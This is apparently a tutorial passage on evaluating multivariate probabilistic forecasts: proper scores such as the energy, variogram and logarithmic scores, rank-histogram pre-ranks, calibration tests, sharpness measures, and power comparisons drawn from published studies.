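If a forecaster adds 10 to every price, the variogram score stays the same but the energy score rises sharply. Because the variogram score does not detect such a common shift, an evaluator should report it together with a strictly proper score, usually the energy score for ensembles or the logarithmic score for densities. The variogram score may in turn reveal a difference in dependence between two forecasts with similar energy scores.

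The sum of the two scores is strictly proper, but reporting them separately is more informative, because the sum depends on an arbitrary weight and hides which part of the forecast was wrong. The CRPS of each outcome helps to interpret differences in the variogram score. If two forecasts have the same marginal distributions, any difference in their variogram scores must come from the dependence. If their marginals differ, the evaluator should check for bias or a wrong spread before attributing the difference to the correlations.

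## Checking calibration and sharpness of a joint forecast

Very different errors can lead to the same score. If the true correlation in the running example is 0, the correct forecast has an expected Dawid–Sebastiani score of 2. The expected score rises to about 2.6 if the forecast mean for one outcome is 0.78 too high, if both variances are half their correct values, or if the forecast reports a correlation of 0.58. Each error needs a different correction, but the score does not show which one occurred. To find out, the evaluator can check each outcome alone, then the joint distribution, and finally the sharpness of the forecast.

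### Each outcome alone

The first step is to draw a PIT or rank histogram for each outcome and read it as for a single quantity. A slope indicates bias, a U shape indicates too little spread, and a hump indicates too much. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, recommend this step because errors in the marginal distributions and in the correlations can offset each other in a joint check. In the running example with correlation 0.8, the sum of the outcomes has variance 3.6. A forecast with correlation 0 and variances of 1.8 gives the sum the same variance, so the histogram for the sum is flat even though the forecast's variances and correlation are both wrong.

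Each outcome needs its own histogram. If price forecasts are too high at night and too low in the evening, the two histograms slope in opposite directions and partly cancel when pooled. Bar heights also vary by chance. With 200 independent cases and 10 bars, a perfectly calibrated forecast puts an average of 20 cases in each bar, with a standard deviation of about 4. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a reliability index that adds up the absolute differences between each bar's share of cases and its expected share. With 200 cases, a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an index of about 0.17, and the index is hard to judge without this benchmark.

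### Ranking joint outcomes

*Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities*, by Gneiting, Stanberry and colleagues, extends the rank histogram to joint forecasts. For each forecast case, a pre-rank function converts the observation and every ensemble member to one number each. The evaluator then ranks the observation's number among those of the members, breaking ties at random. If the observation is statistically indistinguishable from the members, all ranks are equally likely and the histogram of ranks across cases is flat. This holds for any pre-rank function that treats the observation and the members alike.

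Four pre-rank functions are common:

- The multivariate rank of a point is the number of points, including itself, that are no higher than it in any outcome.
- The average rank is the mean of the point's ranks in the separate outcomes.
- Band depth counts, for each outcome, the pairs of other points with one below and one above, and averages these counts. Central points get high values.
- The minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of straight lines that connects a set of points. The evaluator leaves out one point and measures the network connecting the others. Leaving out a central point tends to make it longer, so central points again get high values.

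The table applies all four to an ensemble with four members.

| Point | Multivariate rank | Average rank | Band depth | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member (1, 4) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.71 |
| Member (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.71 |
| Member (3, 5) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6.71 |
| Member (5, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6.71 |
| Observation (4, 3) | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.63 |
| Final rank of the observation | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

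The shape of the histogram has a different meaning for each function.

| Pre-rank | Too many low or high ranks | U shape | Hump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | Bias; with several outcomes, possibly wrong spread or correlation | Too narrow, or correlations too weak | Too wide, or correlations too strong |
| Average rank | Bias (high ranks: forecasts too low) | Too narrow, or correlations too weak | Too wide, or correlations too strong |
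| Band depth | Low: too narrow or biased; high: too wide | Correlations too weak | Correlations too strong |
| Minimum spanning tree | Low: too narrow, biased, or correlations too strong; high: too wide, or correlations too weak | No standard reading | No standard reading |

Some versions of the tree method use the inverse of the length, which reverses the histogram.

The average rank responds to correlation because averaging cancels out independent variation. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues derive this effect for an extreme case where the observed outcomes always move together but the members' outcomes are independent. With 19 members and five outcomes, the average rank has a standard deviation of about 2.6 for a member and 5.5 for the observation, so the observation often ranks very low or very high, which produces the U shape.

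The multivariate rank fails when there are many outcomes. In a simulation with 15 independent outcomes, the histogram looked almost flat even though the forecasts had only half the correct standard deviation. The chance that one member is no higher than another in all 15 outcomes is $2^{-15}$, about 1 in 33,000. Nearly all points therefore tie, and random tie-breaking makes the histogram flat. Larger ensembles did not solve the problem. *Copula Calibration* (Ziegel and Gneiting, 2013) generalises the multivariate rank to the copula PIT, which applies the Kendall distribution to the forecast's joint distribution function at the outcome. The copula PIT does not depend on the order of the outcomes, but it also becomes uninformative when there are many of them, because the joint distribution function is then nearly always close to zero.

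The other three functions can fail too. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 15 outcomes and gave the forecasts several wrong correlation patterns. The average rank histogram was flat when the true correlations oscillated around the forecast ones, although the tree histogram showed a clear error. When the true correlations extended over longer distances than the forecast ones, the average rank histogram showed the error most clearly and the tree histogram was almost flat. They concluded that no single pre-rank function is best.

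They also applied the functions to temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport, made on 823 days for 12 times up to 72 hours ahead. They first corrected the forecasts for each time separately, so the marginal histograms were nearly flat. When they combined the times as if their errors were independent, the average rank histogram was U-shaped. Taking the dependence between times from the original weather ensemble improved the result considerably. Drawing the errors from a normal distribution with the covariance matrix of past errors made the histograms nearly flat.

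### Pre-ranks that target one feature

A U-shaped average rank histogram can mean that the spread is too small or the correlations are too weak. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, argue that a diagnostic plot should be easy to interpret, and propose a separate pre-rank for each feature of interest. Their pre-ranks for location, scale and dependence are

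$$\rho_{\text{loc}}(y)=\bar y,\qquad \rho_{\text{scale}}(y)=s_y^2=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d(y_i-\bar y)^2,\qquad \rho_{\text{dep}}(y;h)=-\frac{1}{s_y^2}\cdot\frac{1}{2(d-h)}\sum_{i=1}^{d-h}(y_i-y_{i+h})^2 .$$

Here $\bar y$ is the mean of the $d$ values in one joint outcome, such as the average price over a day, and $s_y^2$ is their variance. The dependence pre-rank compares values that are $h$ steps apart. At $h=1$, the four hourly values 1, 2, 3, 4 have a dependence pre-rank of −0.4, which is higher than the −1.87 for the same values in the less smooth order 1, 4, 2, 3.

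All three histograms are read like a rank histogram for a single quantity. Too many high ranks mean that the members are too low on average, vary too little from one outcome to the next, or have too little dependence at distance $h$, depending on the histogram.

The scale pre-rank measures how much the values within one joint outcome vary, not how uncertain the forecast is. It also depends on the correlations, so in the running example its expected value is 0.5 at correlation 0 and 0.1 at correlation 0.8. The dependence pre-rank needs at least three quantities, because with two it always equals −2 and the ranks are random.

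Allen and colleagues tested these pre-ranks on 10,000 simulated forecasts with ten outcomes and 20 members. They made the means, variances or correlations too low or too high, one error at a time. Each pre-rank clearly distinguished values that were too low from values that were too high for the property it measures, although the location pre-rank also reacted slightly to errors in scale and dependence. For maps, they add pre-ranks for the share of points above a threshold and for whether the variation is equally strong in different directions.

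In a study of wind forecasts on a grid of 1,056 points in central Europe, the targeted pre-ranks revealed errors that band depth missed. After a standard correction to the forecasts, the band depth histogram was close to flat, but the dependence pre-rank showed that they still greatly underestimated the dependence between neighbouring points, as the uncorrected ensemble had.

Another option is to check the forecast along the directions in which it varies most. Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, project the members and the observation onto the principal components of the forecast's covariance matrix. If a forecast in the running example has correlation 0.8 but the outcomes are uncorrelated, its variance along the diagonal is 1.8 instead of 1, so the histogram has a hump. Along the opposite diagonal its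 variance is only 0.2, so the histogram is U-shaped. In their Gaussian simulations, this check detected every kind of error they tried, including some errors in dependence that other pre-ranks missed. It should work less well for a forecast with equal variances and no correlation, because no direction stands out.

### Transforming one outcome after another

If the forecast supplies conditional distributions, the evaluator can use the Rosenblatt transform, which takes the PIT of each outcome given the earlier ones:

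$$U_1=F_1(y_1),\quad U_2=F_{2\mid1}(y_2\mid y_1),\quad\dots,\quad U_d=F_{d\mid1,\dots,d-1}(y_d\mid y_1,\dots,y_{d-1}).$$

If the forecast is right, these values are uniform and independent of each other. The evaluator has to check both properties, because a forecast that gets the dependence between the quantities wrong can still produce flat histograms.

The values also depend on the order in which the quantities are taken. In the running example with correlation 0.8, the outcome (2, 1) puts $Y_1$ two standard deviations above its mean, so $U_1=0.977$. Given $Y_1=2$, the forecast for $Y_2$ has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6, so the observed 1 is one standard deviation below that mean and $U_2=0.159$. Starting with $Y_2$ instead gives 0.841 for $Y_2$ and then 0.977 for $Y_1$.

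One test for joint forecasts uses the product of these values, which is 0.155 in the first order and 0.822 in the second. Hours have a natural order, but stocks do not, and ten stocks can be arranged in 3.6 million ways. Dovern and Manner (2016) found large differences between orders in their own applications. In *Order Invariant Evaluation of Multivariate Density Forecasts*, they warn that researchers could report only the order that gives the result they want.

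Dovern and Manner avoid this by converting each $U_i$ to the corresponding standard normal value and adding up the squares over all possible sets of conditioning outcomes. With ten outcomes, that requires 5,120 conditional distributions. For a Gaussian forecast, a single order is enough. Dovern and Manner show that the squares then always add up to the squared Mahalanobis distance, whatever the order. In the example, the normal values are 2 and −1 in one order and 1 and 2 in the other, and the squares add up to 5 either way.

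### Ellipsoid coverage at every level

The density-based transform, which the statistician George Box introduced, also reduces each outcome to one number that should be uniform. It is the forecast probability of all points with at least the density of the observation:

$$U=P_F\big(f(X)\ge f(y)\big).$$

$U$ is the probability that the forecast assigns to the highest density region whose boundary passes through the observation. For a Gaussian forecast, the region is an ellipsoid and $U$ is the chi-square distribution function at $D^2$. With two outcomes, $U=1-e^{-D^2/2}$. The outcome (2, 1) above has $D^2=5$ and therefore $U=0.918$, so it lies outside the 90% ellipse but inside the 95% ellipse.

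Since $U\le\tau$ exactly when the ellipsoid with nominal level $\tau$ contains the observation, a single histogram of $U$ shows the coverage at all levels. The bar from 0.8 to 0.9 shows the share of observations between the 80% and 90% ellipsoids. In the two-outcome case, if the forecast variances are half the true ones, the last of ten bars contains 32% of observations instead of 10%. If the forecast ignores a true correlation of 0.8, the first bar contains 15% and the last 12%, so this error is much harder to detect.

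A small ensemble distorts this histogram just as it distorts an ellipsoid's coverage, and for Gaussian ensembles the same F distribution corrects it.

The transform uses only the density at the observation, so it ignores direction. Suppose the forecast treats $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as independent standard normals. In reality $Y_2$ is always 0 and $Y_1$ is always positive, but the distance from the centre has the distribution implied by the forecast. Every prediction ellipse then has perfect coverage and the transform's histogram is flat, although all outcomes lie on one half-line. The marginal histograms would reveal the error, because every PIT for $Y_1$ is above 0.5 and every PIT for $Y_2$ equals 0.5.

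A subtler error also passes the marginal checks. Suppose we draw two independent standard normal outcomes, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, then change the sign of $Y_2$ whenever it differs from that of $Y_1$. Both marginal distributions remain standard normal and each point stays at the same distance from the origin, but the outcomes now always have the same sign and a correlation of 0.64. A forecast that still treats them as independent standard normals has flat marginal histograms, and its ellipses have the correct coverage at every level. But the average rank histogram shows the error, because the two outcomes are high together or low together more often than in the forecast.

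### Tests based on scores

An evaluator needs a formal test to judge whether a histogram's departure from flatness is more than chance. In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) test for auto-calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever they issue a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is stricter than requiring a flat histogram. The unfocused forecaster in the earlier simulation had a flat PIT histogram but was not auto-calibrated. The climatological forecaster was auto-calibrated, though not very informative. Allen and colleagues prove that an auto-calibrated forecast has a flat histogram for every pre-rank that depends only on the outcome.

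Knüppel and colleagues compare the score a forecast received with the scores it would expect if it were right. They do this in two ways:

$$U_S=P_F\big(S(F,X)\le S(F,y)\big),\qquad D_S=S(F,y)-\mathbb E_F\,S(F,X).$$

The score PIT test checks whether $U_S$ is uniform. With the logarithmic score, $U_S$ is the density-based transform. The entropy test checks whether $D_S$ is zero on average. A positive average means the forecasts scored worse than they implied, so they were overconfident.

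With the energy score, both tests need only a sample from the forecast. Half of the sample should be used to compute the distances and the other half for the comparison. Allen and colleagues found that when the same sample members are used for both steps, almost every kind of error produces the same histogram shape, because each member has a distance of zero to itself.

Knüppel and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data with 2 to 50 outcomes. The forecast was always a normal distribution with variances of 1 and correlations of 0.5. They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting and tested at the 5% level. The table shows how often the tests rejected calibration with 10 outcomes and 200 periods.

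| True distribution | Score PIT, logarithmic | Score PIT, energy | Entropy, logarithmic | Entropy, energy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the forecast | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Standard deviations of 1.1 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Correlations of 0.4 | 97% | 58% | 100% | 8% | 47% |
| Heavier tails, same covariances | 100% | 100% | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| Volatility that changes over time | 79% | 54% | 56% | 50% | 18% |

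The tests reject close to the intended 5% of correct forecasts (their size), but the share of wrong forecasts they reject (their power) varies greatly. For a Gaussian forecast, the entropy test with the logarithmic score depends only on means and covariances, so it missed the heavier tails. Wrong correlations were much harder to detect with few outcomes. With two outcomes and 200 periods, even the most powerful test in the study rejected the forecast only 17% of the time. All the score-based tests would also miss the same-sign error, because the forecast in that case is circular and both scores depend only on the distance from its centre.

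Knüppel and colleagues compared a model with time-varying parameters and one with constant parameters, using US economic growth, inflation and short-term interest rates from 1965 to 2021. On data up to 2019, neither the score PIT test nor the entropy test rejected the time-varying model at the 5% level. The score PIT test clearly rejected the constant model at every horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2%, but the entropy test did not. A plot of $D_S$ over time shows why the tests disagreed. The constant model was overconfident before the mid-1980s and too cautious in the 1990s, and these errors cancelled in the average.

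They also forecast the joint returns of ten stock indexes on 2,496 days. Neither test based on the energy score rejected the joint forecast. When they combined the same marginal forecasts as if the indexes were independent, both tests rejected that forecast, with p-values below 0.1%.

Allen and colleagues recommend e-values for monitoring forecasts as observations arrive. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For one-day-ahead forecasts with $m$ members, the evaluator uses past ranks to estimate the probability of today's rank, multiplies it by $m+1$, and keeps a running product of the results. The evaluator can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20, and doesn't need to fix the test's length in advance. Forecasts for several days ahead, or tests with several pre-ranks, need a higher threshold.

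### Measuring sharpness

The usual measures of sharpness for a joint forecast are the determinant of its covariance matrix, the volume of its prediction regions, and the mean distance between two members. They can differ considerably, as the running example shows.

| Correlation | Determinant | Area of the 90% ellipse | Mean distance between two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14.47 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 8.68 | 1.69 |
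| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 1.60 |

The determinant and the area approach zero as the correlation approaches 1, even though each outcome remains as uncertain as before. Such small values are reasonable if the user cares about the difference between the outcomes, but misleading if the user cares about their sum, which becomes more uncertain. The mean distance changes little because it mostly reflects the marginal spreads.

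For forecasts with several peaks, the determinant and the mean distance also count the gaps between the peaks as uncertainty, while the volume of a highest density region does not. But volume is harder to compute, and a few very uncertain days can dominate its average. Taking the $d$-th root of each day's volume before averaging reduces this problem. Changing the units can change how forecasters rank by mean distance, as with the energy score, but not how they rank by determinant or volume.

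### Splitting a score into entropy and divergence

The mean distance also appears in the energy score. If the forecast $F$ is right, the outcome is just another draw from it, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb E\|X-X'\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\| .$$

A calibrated forecast therefore has an expected energy score of half the mean distance between two draws. If the true distribution is $G$, with independent draws $Y$ and $Y'$, the expected score of any forecast splits into two parts:

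$$\mathbb E_G\,\mathrm{ES}(F,Y)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|}_{\text{entropy of }G}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\|X-Y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|}_{\text{divergence of }F\text{ from }G}.$$

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for the correct forecast. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if $F=G$. In the running example with a true correlation of 0.8, the entropy is 0.843. A forecast with correlation 0 has an expected score of 0.868, so its divergence is 0.025.

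Every proper score with finite expected values splits in this way, and each has its own measure of sharpness. For the logarithmic score of a Gaussian forecast, the entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, plus a constant, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The evaluator doesn't know the true distribution, so can't compute either part exactly. But when two forecasters predict the same outcomes, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their expected scores equals the difference between their divergences.

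The split also makes precise the idea of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. If two forecasters are both auto-calibrated, each one's expected energy score is half the average distance between draws from its own forecasts. The forecaster with the smaller distance is sharper by this measure and has the better expected score. Without auto-calibration, a smaller distance may reflect overconfidence.

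### What each measure can detect

| Measure | Marginal calibration | Dependence | Sharpness | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT or rank histogram for each outcome | Yes, with the type of error | No | No | Wrong dependence; errors that cancel over time |
| Pinball loss and interval scores | At the reported levels | No | Yes | Wrong dependence; errors away from the reported levels |
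| CRPS for each outcome | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong dependence; type of error |
| Coverage of a joint region | Partly | Partly | No | Needless size; errors that leave coverage unchanged |
| Average region volume | No | No | Yes | Whether outcomes fall inside |
| Ellipsoidal skill score | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Needless size when coverage is exact |
| Volume plus a fixed penalty | Partly | Partly | Yes | Errors that leave the chosen density region unchanged |
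| Pinball score for ellipsoids | Partly | Partly | Yes | Errors that leave the best ellipsoid unchanged |
| Logarithmic score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Type of error; whether probability lay close to the outcome |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | Means and variances | Correlations | Yes | Anything beyond means and covariances |
| Energy score | Yes | Yes, often weakly | Yes | Type of error |
| Variogram score | Only through differences | Pairs of outcomes | Partly | Common shifts; dependence only among three or more outcomes |
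| Score of a total, peak or other summary | For that summary | Partly | For that summary | Errors that do not affect the summary |
| Copula energy score | No | Yes | No | Marginal errors |
| Conditional CRPS, full chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Type of error |
| Kendall's tau score | No | Only through the ranking of outcomes | Partly | Errors that do not affect the ranking |
| Threshold-weighted energy score | In the chosen region | In the chosen region | In the chosen region | Errors elsewhere |
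| Multivariate rank and copula PIT | Partly | Partly | No | Most errors when there are many outcomes |
| Average rank | Bias and spread | Yes, mixed with spread | No | Biases that cancel between outcomes |
| Band depth and minimum spanning tree | Bias and spread | Yes | No | Direction of a bias |
| Location, scale and dependence pre-ranks | Partly | At the chosen distance | No | Features that none of them measures |
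| Principal-component pre-rank | Along main directions | Correlations | No | Errors that leave those projections unchanged |
| Rosenblatt transform | Yes | Yes | No | Errors that cancel over time |
| Density-based transform and score PIT tests | Partly | Partly | No | Wrong directions at the right distances |
| Entropy test | Average over- or underconfidence | Partly | No | Opposite errors that cancel |
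| Determinant and mean distance | No | No | Yes | Whether the forecast is right |

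## Which errors the scores detect, and how to compare forecasters

A proper score guarantees the right ranking only in expectation. If the true correlation in the running example is 0.8, a forecast with correlation 0 gets a better logarithmic score than the correct forecast on 17% of days. Averaging over more days makes such reversals rarer, but the number of days required for a reliable ranking depends on the score and the error in the forecast. Statisticians have disagreed for over a decade about which scores require the fewest days, mostly because of doubts about the energy score.

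### Early doubts about the energy score

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated 1,000 outcomes from a bivariate normal distribution and scored forecasts with a wrong mean, variance or correlation, using 1,000 draws from each forecast. They measured sensitivity as the percentage by which the wrong forecast's average score exceeded the correct one's. Wrong correlations barely changed the score. When the true correlation was 0.8, a forecast of 0.4 raised the average score by less than 2%.

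They also derived what they called an upper bound. Suppose all outcomes are perfectly correlated and a forecaster treats them as independent, with the right means and variances. The energy score then rises by 7.4% with two outcomes, and by less than 15% with any number of outcomes. This bound applies only to forecasters who ignore dependence. Getting the sign of the dependence wrong can raise the score more. With two outcomes, reporting a correlation of −1 when the truth is 1 raises the expected score by 22%.

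Scheuerer and Hamill reached a similar conclusion in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. They simulated 5 and 15 outcomes from Gaussian and Poisson distributions and compared average scores. The energy score again changed little when the correlations were wrong, while their variogram score separated wrong correlations from correct ones much more clearly. Wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado gave the same result. Of the scores they compared, only the variogram score with $p=0.5$ never ranked a wrong forecast above the correct one.

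### Relative change or statistical significance?

Ziel and Berk replied that relative change is the wrong yardstick. What matters is whether the difference between two average scores is large compared with its random variation. If $\bar\Delta$ is the mean difference over $n$ independent cases and $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual differences, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

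This is the Diebold–Mariano test, proposed in 1995 for point forecasts. A statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The running example shows how much the two measures can differ. The next table gives expected scores when the true correlation is 0.8. The last column gives roughly how many independent cases a test at the 5% level needs to detect the difference with 80% probability.

| Score | Correct forecast | Correlation ignored | Relative change | Cases needed |
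|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.33 | 2.84 | 22% | 20 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 0.98 | 2.00 | 104% | 20 |
| Energy | 0.843 | 0.868 | 3% | 23 |
| Variogram, $p=0.5$ | 0.077 | 0.182 | 136% | 23 |
| Variogram, $p=1$ | 0.145 | 0.535 | 268% | 12 |

The Dawid–Sebastiani and logarithmic scores are equivalent for Gaussian forecasts. The relative change is almost five times as large for the Dawid–Sebastiani score only because it omits a constant, which makes the denominator smaller. The energy score changes by only 3%, but the difference in energy score between the two forecasts also varies little from case to case, so distinguishing them takes about as many cases as it does with the variogram score ($p=0.5$).

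The variogram score with $p=1$ does best here, but this depends on the direction of the error. If the outcomes are independent and the forecast has a correlation of 0.8, $p=1$ needs about 59 cases, compared with 52 for $p=0.5$ and 40 for the logarithmic score.

Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 cases and 16,384 draws per forecast. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the relative change was 5% for the energy score, about 25% for the variogram score and about 175% for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The test statistics differed much less between scores. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score's statistic reached about 4 once the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The corresponding thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score (with $p=1$). Ziel and Berk's own score,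 the product of the CRPS and the copula energy score, had more than twice the relative change of the energy score in the first example, but its test statistics were generally lower.

Comparing different kinds of error fairly requires errors of similar size. Pinson and Tastu's errors in the mean were as large as 15 standard deviations, so they unsurprisingly affected the score far more than errors in correlation did. In a second experiment, Ziel and Berk chose errors that all raised the expected logarithmic score by the same amount. The true correlation was 0.71, and the wrong forecasts included correlations of 0 and 0.89, variances of 0.48 and 2.63 times their true values, and means that were both 0.77 too high. Over 256 cases, the average statistic for every error was between about 3 and 8 with the energy score and between about 5 and 9 with the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score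 cannot detect a common shift in the means, but it detected the wrong variances and correlations.

A third experiment used a distribution far from Gaussian. Three independent standard normal outcomes were drawn, and 5 was added to one of them, chosen at random. The pattern resembles the electricity use of someone who showers at six, seven or eight o'clock. With only 32 cases, the energy score distinguished the true distribution from all seven wrong ones, with average statistics between about 4 and 14. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores, which are not strictly proper, each failed to detect some errors.

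The energy score can therefore be useful even when its relative change is small. But Pinson and Tastu also warned that random error from small samples could hide small differences, and Ziel and Berk mostly avoided that problem by using large ensembles. When Ziel and Berk varied the ensemble size in their third experiment, 16 members were far too few for the energy score to detect most of the errors reliably. Some errors required about 1,000 members, and even 16,384 may not have been enough for the two subtlest. The variogram score worked almost as well with 16 or 32 members as with thousands.

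### Tests on financial data

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, considered these simulations too simple for finance, where volatility changes over time and extreme movements are common. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity indices, with eight series in each dataset. Some models used past data with a fixed dependence structure, and others let volatility or correlations change from day to day. On one date per quarter, they treated each model in turn as the truth, generated 5,000 outcomes from it, and scored all eight models' forecasts against those outcomes.

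The two main measures were the ratio of the average score to the true model's score, averaged over all models, and the error rate, which is the share of single outcomes for which a wrong model scored better than the true one. The table shows the error rates when the true model had changing volatilities and correlations, while the ratios are averages over all true models.

| Score | Average ratio | Error rate |
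|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.23 | 39–42% |
| Variogram, $p=0.5$ | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, $p=1$ | 5.30 | 39–42% |
| Variogram, $p=2$ | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The variogram score with $p=2$ had by far the highest ratio and the worst error rate, because a few very large scores dominated its average. It sometimes ranked a wrong model first even after 5,000 outcomes. Alexander and colleagues concluded that a high ratio is useful only with a low error rate, and that $p=0.5$ was the best choice in most settings.

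This partly agrees with Ziel and Berk's position. Both studies found that relative change can mislead. In the newer study, the energy score had about the same error rate as the variogram score with $p=1$, the version Ziel and Berk tested. The new evidence favours the variogram score with $p=0.5$, at least for heavy-tailed financial data.

The error rate is also an imperfect measure because it ignores the size of the score differences. In the running example, the variogram score with $p=0.5$ ranks the forecast without correlation higher on 29% of days, compared with 17% for the logarithmic score, yet detecting the error takes a similar number of cases with either score. The amount of data required depends on both the mean and the standard deviation of the score difference.

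### A power analysis of five scores

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, made the most systematic comparison of this kind. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a wrong forecast. For each case, they drew $m$ members from the wrong forecast and $m$ from the true distribution, scored both ensembles on the same outcome and took the difference. They estimated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this difference from 1,000 trials. With $n$ cases and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the power is approximately

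$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt n\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}-1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A score that does not respond to an error at all has a power of 5%, the rate of false alarms.

They tested the logarithmic score, the average CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score on 19 types of error:

- Ten were wrong means or spreads of normal or exponential outcomes, either in one outcome or in all of them.
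- One was a failure to forecast skewness.
- Six were correlations that the forecast missed or wrongly added. There were three patterns: equal correlations between all outcomes, correlations with alternating signs, and correlations only within separate pairs.
- Two were a missing or an extra peak, with the mean and covariance matrix correct.

The size of each error was adjusted so that the logarithmic score had 80% power to detect it with 30 cases. The number of outcomes $d$ ranged from 16 to 4,096, and the ensembles had up to 16,384 members.

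With up to 32 outcomes and at least 1,024 members, the CRPS and the energy score detected wrong means about as well as the logarithmic score. When there were fewer members than outcomes, their power fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 cases to reach 80%. The variogram score never had much power against wrong means.

Missing correlations were much harder to detect. The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached 80% power only with 32 outcomes and 16,384 ensemble members, even though the Gaussian data suited it perfectly. The energy score reached 50% with 16 outcomes and at least 8,192 members. The variogram score had at least 20% power with up to 128 outcomes, whatever the ensemble size. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases to match the logarithmic score.

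No alternative to the logarithmic score reliably detected missing skewness or a wrong number of peaks. For skewness, the CRPS reached about 20% power and the energy score stayed near 5%. For an extra peak, only the energy score had more than negligible power, and it reached only about 20% with few outcomes and large ensembles.

Marcotte and colleagues used essentially the same measure as Ziel and Berk, so their more pessimistic results must come from the study design. They had only 30 cases, and the correlations were very weak when there were many outcomes. In another test, with 16 outcomes and 4,096 members, they varied the strength of the missing correlation. All the scores except the CRPS reached full power when the correlation was strong, but the energy score was clearly less reliable than the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores when it was 0.4 or lower. The energy score therefore detects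 strong dependence errors well but is a poor choice for weak ones spread over many outcomes.

Such weak correlations can still have a large effect on the total. In the test with 4,096 outcomes, the forecast missed a correlation of only 0.0012 between any two outcomes, but the variance of their total was about six times what the forecast implied. An evaluator who cares about the total should therefore score the forecast of the total directly.

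To test these findings on realistic data, Marcotte and colleagues trained a forecasting model on the output of solar plants and treated its forecasts as the true distribution. Each forecast had 100 members and covered 9,864 values, and there were 30 cases. They then introduced three errors and calculated how much profit a plant operator would lose by relying on each wrong forecast. The operator chooses which plants to keep running and how much electricity to promise, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The table shows the power of three scores. The logarithmic score had 100% power for all three errors.

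| Error | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The energy and variogram scores always detected the missing correlations but usually missed the most expensive error. The CRPS showed the opposite pattern, which supports using it alongside a score that is sensitive to dependence. Experiments on two other real datasets led to similar conclusions.

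Marcotte and colleagues recommend using many more cases and members than is usual. More cases always increase power, while more members help only up to a limit. Researchers typically evaluate forecasts on just seven cases in one standard electricity dataset, which has 5,790 time points.

### Comparing two forecasters

The Diebold–Mariano test uses paired differences, so both forecasters have to predict the same cases. Pairing removes the variation caused by some cases being harder to predict than others. In the running example, the energy score of either forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.5 from case to case, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.04. If the two forecasts covered different days, detecting the missing correlation would take about 7,000 days for each forecast, instead of 23 shared days.

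Suppose two companies forecast the next day's hourly electricity prices for 100 days. Company A's energy score is lower than B's by 0.3 on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 2. If the days are independent, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{100}=0.2$ and the test statistic is 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so the data do not settle which company is better. If the true difference $\delta$ is 0.3, the number of days needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

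$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.8\times 2}{0.3}\right)^2\approx 350 .$$

The evaluator should take $s$ and a plausible or practically important $\delta$ from earlier data before the comparison starts. Stopping as soon as the result becomes significant would produce too many false positives.

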